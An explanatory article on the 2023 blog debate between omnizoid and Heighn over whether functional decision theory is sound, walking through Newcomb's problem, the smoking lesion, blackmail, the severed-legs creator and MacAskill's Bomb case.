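# The debate between omnizoid (Bentham's Bulldog) and Heighn over functional decision theory

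## Functional decision theory and how the debate ran

In September 2023, omnizoid and Heighn debated in a series of blog posts whether functional decision theory (FDT) is a sane account of rational choice. omnizoid, who also blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, had called the theory crazy. Heighn, who had been defending it on the forum LessWrong since 2021, thought it correct. Most of the argument concerns thought experiments in which someone predicts what a person will do and sets up their circumstances based on that prediction.

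### What to suppose when you suppose an act

Decision theory is the study of how someone with given beliefs and wants ought to choose. The standard recipe is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome (dollars stand in for it in the examples below). For each act, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, and then she takes the act with the highest total. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, the paper that set out FDT, write the total for an act a as

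EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

Here x is whatever the agent has observed, the sum runs over the outcomes o, and P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of o on the supposition that she does a. The rival theories can all accept this formula, but they interpret the hooked arrow differently because they disagree about what an agent should suppose when she supposes that she does a.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) has the simplest answer. The agent supposes she has learned that she does a, as if she had read it in tomorrow's newspaper, and works out how good that news would be:

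EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)

P is her probability distribution over how the world might be, V is the utility of the outcome, E is the expected value, and argmax gives the act that makes the expression largest.

News can mislead, though. Suppose a sensible woman may pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If you heard that she took the $1, you would guess that she had a reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for dollar bills. If she simply took the $1 in the situation as it is, she would be $99 poorer. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells her to attend to the second thought. She supposes that something sets her act to a from outside. Whatever the act causes changes with it, and everything else stays as it was:

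CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

G is a map of what causes what, and "do" is an operator that Yudkowsky and Soares borrow from Judea Pearl's work on causation.

An FDT agent makes the same sort of cut in a different place. She has a decision procedure, a function that maps what she knows to what she does, and she supposes that this function has the output a. Her body then does a, but so does anything else that runs on the same function:

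FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The formula isn't circular, because the FDT(P, G, x) on the right is a variable in the agent's picture of the world. It stands for whatever her procedure outputs, and she can reason about it before she knows its value. G now has to include logical connections as well as causal ones. In most of ordinary life the three formulas pick the same act, because the only things that correlate with a person's act are the things it causes.

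### Subjunctive dependence

Heighn (2025), in *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, uses a calculator to explain how something other than a person could run on that person's decision procedure. To predict what a calculator will show for 34 + 42, you need to know that it does addition. Then you can add the numbers yourself and get 76. Neither answer causes the other. They agree because you and the calculator computed the same function, which has only one value for those inputs.

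When two systems compute the same function, both depend on it, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. This differs from mere correlation. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. Subjunctive dependence can still hold when there is some error. A predictor whose model of a person is slightly wrong is like a calculator that occasionally gives a wrong answer, and one can still infer a good deal about one output from the other.

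The paper's clearest illustration, which involves no predictor, puts an agent and her psychological twin in separate rooms, where each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent holds her twin's choice fixed and sees that defecting pays $1,000 more either way, so she defects, and so does her twin. An FDT agent reasons that her twin's decision procedure will reach the same conclusion as hers, so the only possible outcomes are the two in which their choices match, and she cooperates.

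However, if her procedure in fact outputs "cooperate", it does so as a matter of mathematics, so to weigh defecting she has to imagine a function giving a value it cannot give. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles, and nobody has a settled account of how to reason with them. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Their formula works once somebody supplies the map G, but they write that working out the logical part of that map from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

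### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

The standard starting point in this field is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A holding $1,000 and an opaque box B holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only B ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice and left, having put the million in B if and only if she predicted one-boxing.

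Take the FDT agent first. She supposes that her procedure outputs "one box". The predictor's model of her then says the same, apart from a 1% chance of error, so B is full with probability 0.99, and she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If her procedure outputs "two boxes", B is full only when the predictor slipped, and she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She takes one box. An EDT agent gets the same two figures by treating her choice as evidence about the box. (The paper prints $999,000 for her one-boxing, which is a slip in the arithmetic.)

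With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the argument still works with accuracy far below 99%.

The CDT agent instead reasons that the money is already in the box or it isn't, so she gives "full" the same probability p for both acts. One box is worth p × $1,000,000. Two boxes are worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is exactly $1,000 more whatever p is. She takes both and usually gets only $1,000, because the predictor foresaw her choice and left the box empty. omnizoid relays a good argument from CDT's defenders, that a kind friend who could see into the boxes would tell you to take both, whatever they contained. He leans towards CDT himself. He used to have the intuition that one should take one box, but gave it up when he considered the smoking lesion, the other standard case.

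FDT has agreed with EDT so far, but the two differ in the lesion case. In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes people to love smoking, and 99% of those who have it develop a fatal lung cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. She cannot tell whether she has the lesion. An EDT agent refrains, because smoking would be evidence that she will get cancer. Some refined versions of EDT smoke here, but they also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent smokes, because refraining would not remove a lesion.

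An FDT agent also smokes. The lesion doesn't compute her decision procedure, so when she imagines the procedure giving a different output, her chance of cancer stays at p. Refraining is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000, and smoking is worth $1,000 more. The CDT agent made the same calculation about the two boxes. The FDT agent rejects it in that case because the predictor modelled her, which the lesion did not do.

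That difference may just be a way of getting the answers one wants. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent must treat the two cases alike, because in both a background process she cannot affect determines whether she gets the million, and she then decides about a sure thousand. Yudkowsky replied by imagining a CDT agent who is given the chance to make two binding promises. She could promise to one-box before the predictor makes the prediction, and she could promise not to smoke before the cancer spreads. She would readily make the first promise and refuse the second. This shows a difference between a predictor and a lesion that even CDT recognises. It doesn't show that she should take one box when she made no promise and the predictor has already left, so a defender of CDT can accept the difference and still reject one-boxing in that case.

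### What an FDT agent does with what she sees

The theories also differ in a way the formulas don't show, and several of omnizoid's examples depend on this difference. When a CDT or EDT agent observes something, she drops every possibility inconsistent with it. An FDT agent uses the observation to identify which output she is choosing, namely her output given that observation. She still counts what that output brings about in situations where she never makes the observation.

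Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows how this works. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival, and the driver can detect a lie with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT agent won't pay because she has nothing more to gain by it. An EDT agent won't pay either, because given that she is already safe, paying only indicates that she will have $1,000 less. Both know this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there.

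The FDT agent pays. In the city, she asks what her decision procedure should output on arriving safely, and she treats the driver's earlier prediction in the desert as depending on the answer. If the driver is wrong 1% of the time about both those who would pay and those who would refuse, a procedure that pays has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, and a procedure that refuses has an expected loss of $990,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. FDT says to leave the $1,000 behind there even when the agent can see that box B is full, which many people who find paying the driver sensible consider absurd.

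### How omnizoid states the theory

In his first reply to Heighn, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid (2023) summarizes FDT as the view, roughly, that you should act in the ways whose practitioners end up with the most utility. This isn't equivalent to the definition in the paper. In the smoking lesion problem, people who refrain from smoking mostly lack the lesion, so they mostly live and end up with more utility than smokers. Omnizoid's summary therefore implies that one should refrain, whereas FDT recommends smoking.

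Omnizoid knew the difference between the loose and strict versions of FDT. In his original post on Yudkowsky, he correctly says that FDT permits smoking, because the output of your brain has no effect on whether you have a lesion. Years later, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, omnizoid (2026) has the agent look for the output of her algorithm that would bring the most expected utility, evaluated as if from the start of time. He warns that merely counting up how well one would expect to do turns the theory into a kind of EDT. The loose and strict versions give the same advice when a predictor really does run the agent's procedure, as in most of the cases the two men argued about. They give different advice when a lesion is involved, as in one case from the debate.

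### The posts

omnizoid first made the charge in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*, which was up on his blog and on LessWrong by 27 August 2023. Decision theory was one of the three subjects on which he accused Yudkowsky of a critical error, between philosophical zombies and animal consciousness. He admitted to knowing much less about it than about zombies, and he leaned on two philosophers who knew more. Wolfgang Schwarz had refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). William MacAskill, better known as a founder of effective altruism, wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), in which he says he is "not much of a decision theorist". From Schwarz omnizoid took a blackmail case and a case called Procreation. From MacAskill he took one called Bomb, along with the principle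 it is meant to support, that someone who is certain of the state of the world and of every payoff should take the act that pays most.

On 29 August, according to the index of posts on LessWrong's *Functional Decision Theory* page, omnizoid invited anyone interested to debate him publicly. Heighn was an obvious candidate because he had already written about some of the same issues, in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* in November 2021 and a reply to Schwarz in January 2022. The two chatted briefly and agreed on a short debate, with Heighn to open.

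In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* (4 September 2023), Heighn answered the borrowed cases one at a time. He also rejected a further objection from MacAskill's critique, which omnizoid had not quoted, about a predictor who relies on a lesion. omnizoid first replied within the next ten days. He declined to go line by line because he thought Heighn's answers all rested on one mistake, and he added a new case about a creator who makes only people who will cut off their own legs. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* (14 September), Heighn suggested that the crux might be whether "what kind of agent should I want to be?" and "what should I do now?" are the same question. omnizoid replied between then and 18 September with *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, in which he reduced the dispute to four disagreements and said this would probably be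 his last word. Heighn closed the series with *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #5* (18 September) and devoted much of the post to MacAskill's lesion case.

In numbering the titles, Heighn counted omnizoid's unnumbered replies as the second and fourth posts. "FDT is crazy", a phrase used in discussions of the debate, refers to omnizoid's view and is not the title of any of these posts. Both writers later returned to the subject, Heighn on 21 August 2025 with the post that includes the calculator, and omnizoid in 2026 with what he called his comprehensive case against the theory.

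## omnizoid's position: choose the act that is best once you are in the situation

omnizoid concedes more to FDT than the word "crazy" suggests. He agrees that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer than people who take two, and that anyone who can bind herself in advance to act as FDT advises often should. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* he denies that this settles what to do once the boxes are in front of you. He thinks a theory of rationality should say what it is wise to do now, in the situation you are actually in. FDT, in his view, answers a different question, about what kind of agent it pays to be.

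The two questions usually have the same answer. One commenter on the debate gave the example of someone deciding whether to skip today's exercise. It makes sense for her to ask whether she wants to be a person who skips, because skipping today makes her more likely to skip tomorrow. A CDT agent can take that into account too, since it is ordinary cause and effect. The answers differ when somebody rewards you for a disposition (a settled tendency to act in some way) before you have to act on it.

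Another commenter quoted a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, which Parfit took from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The police are fifteen minutes away, and if the man hands over the gold, the robber will probably kill them all anyway, because they could describe his car. The man swallows a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children and would like him to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber can only flee. Taking the drug is sensible, but what the man does under its influence is not, even though it is lucky for everyone that he is in that state.

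omnizoid sees the FDT agent's odder choices in the same way. It can be rational to turn yourself into someone who will act irrationally later, and the later acts are still irrational. He adds that FDT's defenders can't insist that rational people always come out ahead, since a demon who tortured people for being rational would make them lose too. In his 2026 post he turns this into a point about the burden of proof. FDT's defenders say that their theory gets people the most utility. That counts in its favour only if a beneficial disposition and a rational act can never differ, which is exactly what the two sides disagree about.

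This is a good objection to one argument for FDT, but it doesn't show that FDT's advice is bad. A defender could admit that acting rationally sometimes leaves you worse off and still think the FDT agent is acting rationally. To argue that the advice is bad, omnizoid relies on cases.

### The blackmail case

In omnizoid's first case, a blackmailer picks one victim a year, and the chance that he picks someone who wouldn't give in is one in a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros). He has picked you, and he will tell everyone in the world your most embarrassing secrets unless you give him a dollar. According to omnizoid, FDT implies that you should refuse, because blackmailers almost never bother people who refuse. But omnizoid thinks you should obviously hand over the dollar.

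Heighn noticed that this description doesn't say how the blackmailer chooses his victims. Maybe he threatens everybody, and only one person in a googol refuses to pay. Nearly all his victims would then be payers, just as omnizoid says, but refusing wouldn't protect anyone. An FDT agent would expect to be threatened even if her decision procedure refused, so she would pay the dollar to keep her secrets. FDT's advice depends on how likely a refuser is to be threatened, and omnizoid gave only the chance that a victim would refuse.

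So Heighn specified that the blackmailer first runs your decision procedure to predict whether you would pay $1, and that this prediction is wrong once in a googol times. The blackmailer threatens you only if he predicts that you will pay. Heighn put the damage from the secrets at $1,000,000. omnizoid didn't challenge this version in his replies, and his own blackmail case from 2026, in which a reliable predictor demands $100 only from people who would give in, has the same structure.

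The two men can then do two different sums, and both sums are correct:

| | Expected loss before any threat | Loss once the threat has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | (1 − 10⁻¹⁰⁰) × $1, or almost exactly $1 | $1 |
| Refuse | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ × $1,000,000 = $10⁻⁹⁴ | $1,000,000 |

Heighn chooses by the first column, arguing that the decision is also made in the blackmailer's head when he predicts it. omnizoid chooses by the second, where paying saves you $999,999. The example doesn't need a number as large as a googol, since refusing is better in the first column as long as the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million times.

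omnizoid took the case from Schwarz, who had set it up with more care. Schwarz's blackmailer is extremely reliable but can make mistakes, so even a committed refuser might one day get a letter from him. His victim is also certain that she will never be in a similar situation again. In ordinary life it can make sense to refuse a blackmailer because it discourages the next one, and a CDT agent would count that as a reason. Schwarz removes it. His victim has received the threat, and as he puts it, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

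Schwarz also points out that most of the value FDT assigns to refusing comes from situations in which nobody has asked the agent for money, so she has nothing to refuse. He concludes that FDT's defenders should stop describing it as a theory about what would happen if the agent did the act. This fits omnizoid's diagnosis well, but it doesn't show that FDT addresses the wrong question.

Right after calling FDT's advice insane, Schwarz admits that this is "not much of an objection", because Yudkowsky and Soares disagree and neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. omnizoid quotes Schwarz's argument in his original post but leaves out this admission.

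Schwarz does offer a way to get the benefits of refusing without FDT, which is to give a CDT agent enough pride that she would rather bring the blackmailer down with her than submit. Refusing is then what she most wants to do, even after the letter arrives, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. Schwarz says that if he wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. However, this works by changing what the agent wants, so someone who cares only about her money and her secrets still has to choose between the two columns.

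### The creator who wants severed legs

omnizoid considers one of his own examples the most worth discussing. In it, a creator is very likely to make people who will cut off their own legs once they exist, although doing so benefits no one. omnizoid says that, according to FDT, a person the creator has made should cut off her legs, because people who would do so are more likely to exist and so do better on average.

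Heighn again found the problem underspecified and wrote out his interpretation. In his version, the creator can predict almost perfectly whether a person would cut off her legs, and he creates only people he predicts will do so. Existing with legs is better than existing without them, which is better than not existing. omnizoid confirmed this reading in a comment and said he thought his original had been clear enough. Heighn replied that omnizoid hadn't mentioned subjunctive dependence in the original, which matters because without it, under FDT she should keep her legs.

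On his own version of the problem, Heighn accepts that FDT agents cut off their legs, because otherwise they wouldn't exist. omnizoid answers that you only make decisions after you exist, and by then the probability that you don't exist is zero whatever you do. He adds that if the creator mistakenly makes a CDT agent, that agent does better than the FDT agents because she keeps her legs.

A commenter under omnizoid's original post objected that a good enough predictor would never create such a person, so the example comes close to contradicting itself. omnizoid replied that the creator could be wrong once in a million times. The commenter answered that a person created by such an error has simply won the lottery, and that her way of choosing doesn't generally win. This is true, but it doesn't help her decide whether to pick up the saw, since being lucky gives her no obvious reason to give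 up what she won.

In omnizoid's improved 2026 version of the case, everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates each person to find out whether they would, thirty years after waking, painfully cut off their leg for no benefit. He is right 99.9% of the time, and he wakes only the people he predicts would do it. Suppose waking up has value W for you, losing the leg has value −L, and the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of people. Before the prediction, a decision procedure that cuts has an expected value of 0.999 × (W − L), and one that refuses has an expected value of 0.001 × W. The procedure that cuts is better unless losing the leg would cancel about 99.9% of the value of waking up. But once you have been awake for thirty years, cutting off your leg makes you worse off by L and brings no benefit.

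This version is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on whether failing to come into existence can be bad for someone. The sleepers already exist, and they have had thirty years to enjoy what they got for their disposition.

A defender of FDT can still reply that if the predictor runs a detailed enough simulation, you might be in it now, in which case your choice affects whether the real you wakes up. A commenter in 2023 thought the whole disagreement might depend on this, because omnizoid's argument works if you can be certain that you are in the real world. omnizoid answered in 2026 that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and you know that you are. He also argued that a simulated person who cared only about herself would have no reason to make sacrifices for the one outside. The second argument is better, but it assumes that the agent cares only about herself.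 If she thought she might be the simulation and wanted the real sleeper to wake up, she would have a reason to cut even by CDT's standards.

### Stating the dispute without the word "rational"

Several readers suspected that omnizoid and Heighn were only arguing about the word "rational." One commenter asked omnizoid to stop using it and say what he was trying to accomplish. If FDT makes people better off on average, and CDT only lets them write in their diaries about how rational they are, the commenter thought FDT was clearly better. Another asked him to explain the debate to a foreigner who had never heard the word and had no particular respect for academics. It was unclear what was left to disagree about, since both sides seemed to agree that FDT agents get more money in Newcomb's problem, that CDT agents do better once a blackmailer has made his threat, and that he threatens FDT agents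 less often.

A third reader answered on omnizoid's behalf, using the word "useful" instead. You can ask which act is most useful in this situation, or you can ask which way of making decisions is most useful in general and which act it leads to here. CDT answers the first question, and FDT answers something like the second. A way of making decisions can be useful even though it sometimes leads to a useless act, if other people can tell that you use it and reward you for it.

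This clarifies the debate and explains why omnizoid and Heighn can agree on all the numbers, but they still disagree about what to do. If both had received a blackmail letter and wanted the same things, omnizoid would pay and Heighn would refuse, even if neither had a concept of rationality.

In a comment on omnizoid's first reply, a reader suggested that the two sides differ in what they care about: an FDT agent acts as if she cared equally about every copy of herself, and a CDT agent as if she cared only about the copy she finds herself to be. Wei Dai, whose updateless decision theory was a forerunner of FDT, thought this explained why many people find such theories counterintuitive, but he denied that it made the dispute mostly verbal. He wrote that people do seem to have the narrower values, but that anyone who could modify herself would have an incentive to get rid of them, and that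 what to do about this is a big open problem.

Heighn rejected the suggestion entirely, pointing out that an FDT agent cooperates with her psychological twin without caring about the twin. The commenter replied that the suggestion was meant for cases where one copy makes itself worse off to benefit the others. The blackmail case is an example, because the rare FDT agent who gets the letter loses $1,000,000 under a policy that spares nearly everyone else who follows it.

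### Why "crazy" and not merely "false"

When omnizoid calls functional decision theory "crazy", he means that almost anyone who thought seriously about it for long enough, without being biased or misled, would give it up. He admits that people usually save this sort of accusation for creationism or a flat Earth. He calls the theory crazy, not its defenders, many of whom he considers smart.

Omnizoid reported much less confidence than those comparisons suggest. In comments under his original post, he said he was about 95% sure that FDT is wrong and called it the weakest of his examples against Yudkowsky. He gave one-boxing a 35% chance of being right. He was 95% sure that you shouldn't cut off your legs for the creator, and 80% sure that the opposite view is crazy in his sense.

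Part of his case for the word rests on expert opinion. He wrote that he knew of no academic decision theorist who accepted FDT, and that people who knew the subject laughed when he brought it up. He did not count his own opinion, calling himself "a random undergraduate who no one should defer to". He argued that if 99.9% of the people who seriously study a topic agree on something and you disagree, you should think that your reasoning has gone wrong.

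Heighn first responded that these people should write up a critique. In his closing post, he agreed that disagreeing with 99.9% of the people who study the subject seriously would be a pretty good sign of error, but he asked omnizoid to define "seriously" and produce the study behind the figure. omnizoid had no such study, though he had offered the number only as a hypothetical. He had also said that perhaps every practising decision theorist rejects FDT, and he needed evidence for that too.

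When a commenter pressed him for names, omnizoid gave Schwarz, MacAskill and a friend who was doing a PhD. Of the three, only Schwarz is an established specialist. Schwarz does think that FDT's recommendations are insane, but he also thought the FDT paper made a significant point. Although he found it unclear and badly argued, he advised the journal to allow revision and resubmission, a recommendation that a flat-Earther would not get from a referee at a geology journal. The editors rejected the paper because it had already been through a round of revisions. Schwarz says the paper didn't convince him, but he didn't consider that a reason to reject it, since published papers rarely convince him either.

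In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy*, a leading philosophy journal, published "Cheating Death in Damascus", in which the philosopher Ben Levinstein and Soares defended FDT. A commenter told omnizoid that this took FDT out of the crank category, at least sociologically. omnizoid had already allowed for one or two such papers. In his 2026 post he counted Levinstein as FDT's only academic supporter, then corrected the number to zero when he learned that Levinstein doesn't hold the theory. So the paper is good evidence that experts found FDT worth discussing, but not that any of them believe it.

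In the 2026 post, omnizoid also makes a better version of the argument from expertise. Many newcomers to decision theory like something close to FDT, but nearly all professional decision theorists reject it, and FDT's defenders need to explain this pattern. omnizoid adds that academics have often written papers explaining their reasons, which he takes as a sign that they are right. Yet the two critiques he recommends, by MacAskill and Schwarz, are blog posts. It is also unclear how many decision theorists have thought about FDT. One commenter in 2023 said that everyone in the discussion would bet $1,000 on earth scientists dismissing a flat Earth, but doubted that omnizoid would bet the same on decision theorists dismissing FDT.

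At least one published decision theorist, who claims only just to qualify as one, has since partly defended FDT. In a 2026 reply to omnizoid, this writer accepts that FDT as written relies on counterpossibles and on an undefined notion of two algorithms being the same. The writer instead defends a variant whose agent follows CDT by default. The agent departs from CDT only when it can find, by ordinary testing, a process in the world that computes the same function as it does, and can gain by acting on that. The writer says that when an agent refuses to pay and suffers for it, critics judge the one branch in which things went badly, while defenders judge the policy. The writer doesn't think the word "rational" settles which of them is correct, and regards the dispute as one of the oldest in game theory, about whether to honour a commitment once it no longer benefits the person who made it.

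## Heighn's position: choosing an act is choosing what kind of agent to be

In his second post of the debate, Heighn rejected the distinction omnizoid relies on, arguing that "what should I do here?" and "what kind of agent do I want to be?" are the same question. He reasoned that the only way to do X is to have a decision procedure that outputs X in that situation. Anyone with such a procedure is an X-ing agent, and an X-ing agent does X. So it is wise to do X exactly when you should want to be an X-ing agent.

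omnizoid replied that Heighn had asserted this "seemingly without argument". That is a little unfair, because there is an argument, but it has a gap. Heighn shows that nobody can do X without being an X-ing agent, or be one without doing X. It doesn't follow that the two are equally good for you. For the blackmail victim, being a person who refuses keeps nearly all threats away, while refusing costs her $1,000,000 once a threat has arrived. Both things are true of the same woman, and she still has to decide which of them should guide her.

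MacAskill had already proposed a way to separate the questions. The goal in chess is checkmate, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early, than by thinking only about checkmate. Moral philosophers similarly distinguish a criterion of rightness, the standard that makes an act right, from the procedure a person should use to decide. MacAskill suggests using CDT to judge acts, characters and rules separately. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because other people can tell what sort of person you are. On his reading, FDT is mostly about which procedure is best to have, so he finds it odd to treat it as a rival to CDT and EDT.

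Abram Demski, who works on theories related to FDT, replied to MacAskill that these distinctions don't remove the difficulty. A CDT agent who could choose a procedure for her later problems would often pick FDT over CDT, whereas an FDT agent would keep FDT. Demski thinks an agent using the best procedure should follow the best policy, and that following it should mean taking the best acts. This is a good reason to hope for a theory that gives Heighn's two questions the same answer, though MacAskill can still say that their answers differ.

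### The decision made twice

To close the gap, Heighn needs the premise he used in the blackmail case, that the agent's procedure also makes the decision in the predictor's head. In the severed-legs case, the creator doesn't create the agent if her procedure decides in his head to keep her legs.

omnizoid's answer was that people decide only once they exist, but he added that their decisions do of course influence whether they exist. That is a strange thing for someone who leans towards CDT to concede, since a CDT agent holds the creator's prediction fixed. His position is stronger without the concession.

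He is right about when people decide. If you work out in your head what a calculator will show, the calculator hasn't done anything yet. But FDT can hold without the agent deliberating inside the predictor, as long as she and the predictor compute the same function and she may treat its earlier result as depending on the output she is now choosing. A CDT agent refuses to treat the result that way. Heighn's equivalence therefore follows if you already accept FDT's account of what to suppose when considering an act, but not if you accept CDT's. It explains well how an FDT agent thinks, but gives omnizoid no independent reason to adopt FDT.

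### Bomb

MacAskill designed a case called Bomb to show how much harm this way of thinking can do. You are the last person in the universe. Your life is happy, and nobody will ever predict your choices again. You must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death.

A predictor who died long ago simulated you to see whether you would take the Left or Right box. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and otherwise kept Left empty. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left you a note explaining that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left.

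CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left "in the full knowledge" that doing so will kill her. He thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that people who are certain of the state of the world and of the payoffs should choose the option with the highest payoff. He built the case to support this principle and thinks any plausible theory should respect it. He answers the objection that nobody is ever completely certain of such things by saying that people treat their evidence as certain, and that he could write a similar principle for someone who is only nearly certain.

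Heighn defends taking Left by calculating from before the prediction. Suppose the woman's life is worth D dollars to her. If her procedure outputs Left, she dies only when the predictor errs, so her expected loss is 10⁻²⁴ × D. If it outputs Right, she loses $100. The two are equal when

D = $100 / 10⁻²⁴ = $10²⁶

This is about a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. Heighn says she should take Left unless she values her life at more than that.

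The calculation changes once she has seen the bomb. If she believes the note with probability q, taking Left has an expected loss of q × D, while Right still costs $100. If she values her life at $10 million, Right is better unless q is below 1 in 100,000.

Heighn says that Guaranteed Payoffs, if it applies at all, should apply when the decision is first made, in the predictor's head. At that point, taking Left virtually guarantees that you live for free. But this changes the principle, because MacAskill's version concerns someone who knows the state of the world, and when the predictor runs her simulation there is no fact yet about whether Left holds a bomb. Demski says outright that FDT disagrees with the principle in general.

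There is a decent case for rejecting Guaranteed Payoffs. A commenter on omnizoid's first reply imagined a bet in which you pay $1 if a coin lands tails and receive $20 if it lands heads. The bet has an expected value of $9.50. But once the coin has landed tails, you know everything relevant, and if you follow Guaranteed Payoffs, you keep your dollar. Nobody who can foresee this will bet with you unless you can bind yourself to pay. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same problem when she reaches the city. Anyone who thinks she should pay the driver then, purely because he predicted it, has rejected the principle.

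Demski says that someone who objects to FDT's advice in Bomb is like a gambler who complains after losing a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, even though the bet was a good one. But the woman in front of the boxes can still take Right, so she is more like a gambler who has seen the dice and can still withdraw his stake.

Demski answers that a decision problem should include how people come to face it. If you tell an FDT agent only that Left kills her and Right costs $100, she takes Right like everyone else. The predictor and her error rate make it a different problem. MacAskill put them in the story, so Demski thinks it is fair to count the outcomes in which there is no bomb. In 2026, omnizoid replied to this kind of argument that it doesn't matter how rare the case is, because the bomb is in the box and the woman knows what will happen if she takes it.

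MacAskill also worried that judging an act by the probabilities you started with would make you ignore what you learn. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. You should obviously order hummus. Demski agrees, and says this kind of theory recommends it too. The agent evaluates a rule for what to do given each thing she might learn, and the best rule, even by her original probabilities, is to order whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer. The problem in Bomb arises because the predictor's behavior in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another.

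### What the simulation saw

MacAskill's description doesn't specify what the simulated woman saw, and a commenter on his critique pointed out that this matters. If she saw an empty Left box, she took it, as anyone would. A bomb in the real Left box would then mean the predictor had made a mistake, and an FDT agent should take Right. The theories give different answers only if the simulated woman saw a bomb too.

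Another commenter, writing under Heighn's opening post, noticed that the predictor can't be wrong about a CDT agent who sees what is in the box. Such an agent takes Right if there is a bomb and Left if there isn't, so either prediction would come true. A kind predictor could predict Left and let her leave without paying.

Commenters on Heighn's 2025 post worked out a further problem that the note causes. An FDT agent chooses a function from information to acts. If there are never any notes, she has one possible input and therefore two possible functions. If there might be a note, she has three possible inputs (no note, a note predicting Left, and a note predicting Right) and two acts available for each, which makes 2³ = 8 functions.

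One of these functions takes Left when there is no note and otherwise does the opposite of what the note predicts. Suppose the predictor leaves a note with probability p and the note is truthful with probability t. The predictor is wrong about an agent with this function whenever it leaves a truthful note, so its error rate is at least p × t, and it is wrong every time if it always leaves a truthful note. MacAskill stipulated an error rate of 10⁻²⁴, so p × t can't be larger than that.

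The commenter who did this calculation concluded that MacAskill had analysed a case without notes and applied the answer to a case with one. This commenter thought an FDT agent would take Right on almost any assumption about the notes. That is too strong because, as someone else in the thread observed, the answer depends on what the predictor was predicting. If she predicted that you would take Right whatever notes you saw, and you wouldn't have, she has made a mistake and you should take Right. If she predicted what you would do on reading this note, an FDT agent still takes Left, because the agent's response to that note determines whether the predictor plants the bomb.

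MacAskill could repair the case by having the predictor first simulate you with the bomb and the note in front of you. If the simulated you takes Right, she sets up the bomb and the note. If the simulated you takes Left, she leaves the box empty and writes no note. An agent who defies notes would then receive one only by mistake, so the stated error rate is possible.

This predictor has to know what you would do in a situation that may never occur. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), by the decision theorist who partly defended FDT against omnizoid, compares the predictor to a ransomware gang that attacks only companies it expects to pay. An FDT agent treats the gang as she would treat the blackmailer, and suffers badly on the rare occasions when the gang predicts wrongly. So MacAskill did leave something out of Bomb, but adding it doesn't save the unlucky FDT agent from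 burning.

A real person should take Right in any case. As one commenter noted, even slight uncertainty about the setup makes Left too dangerous. If the woman values her life at $10 million and thinks there is more than a 1 in 100,000 chance that the bomb is there whatever her procedure outputs, the risk outweighs the $100. An FDT agent would agree, so the theories give different advice only to someone who trusts the dead predictor far more than anyone could reasonably trust a stranger's note.

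### Whether you could be the simulation

In his 2025 post, Heighn objected to MacAskill's claim that the woman knows she will burn. He argued that she can't tell whether she is the real woman or the simulated one, because both see the same relevant things. If either could tell which she was, this would affect her decision, and their decisions would no longer depend on the same procedure. When the simulated woman takes Left, nobody burns, because the predictor leaves the box empty, and the real woman saves $100.

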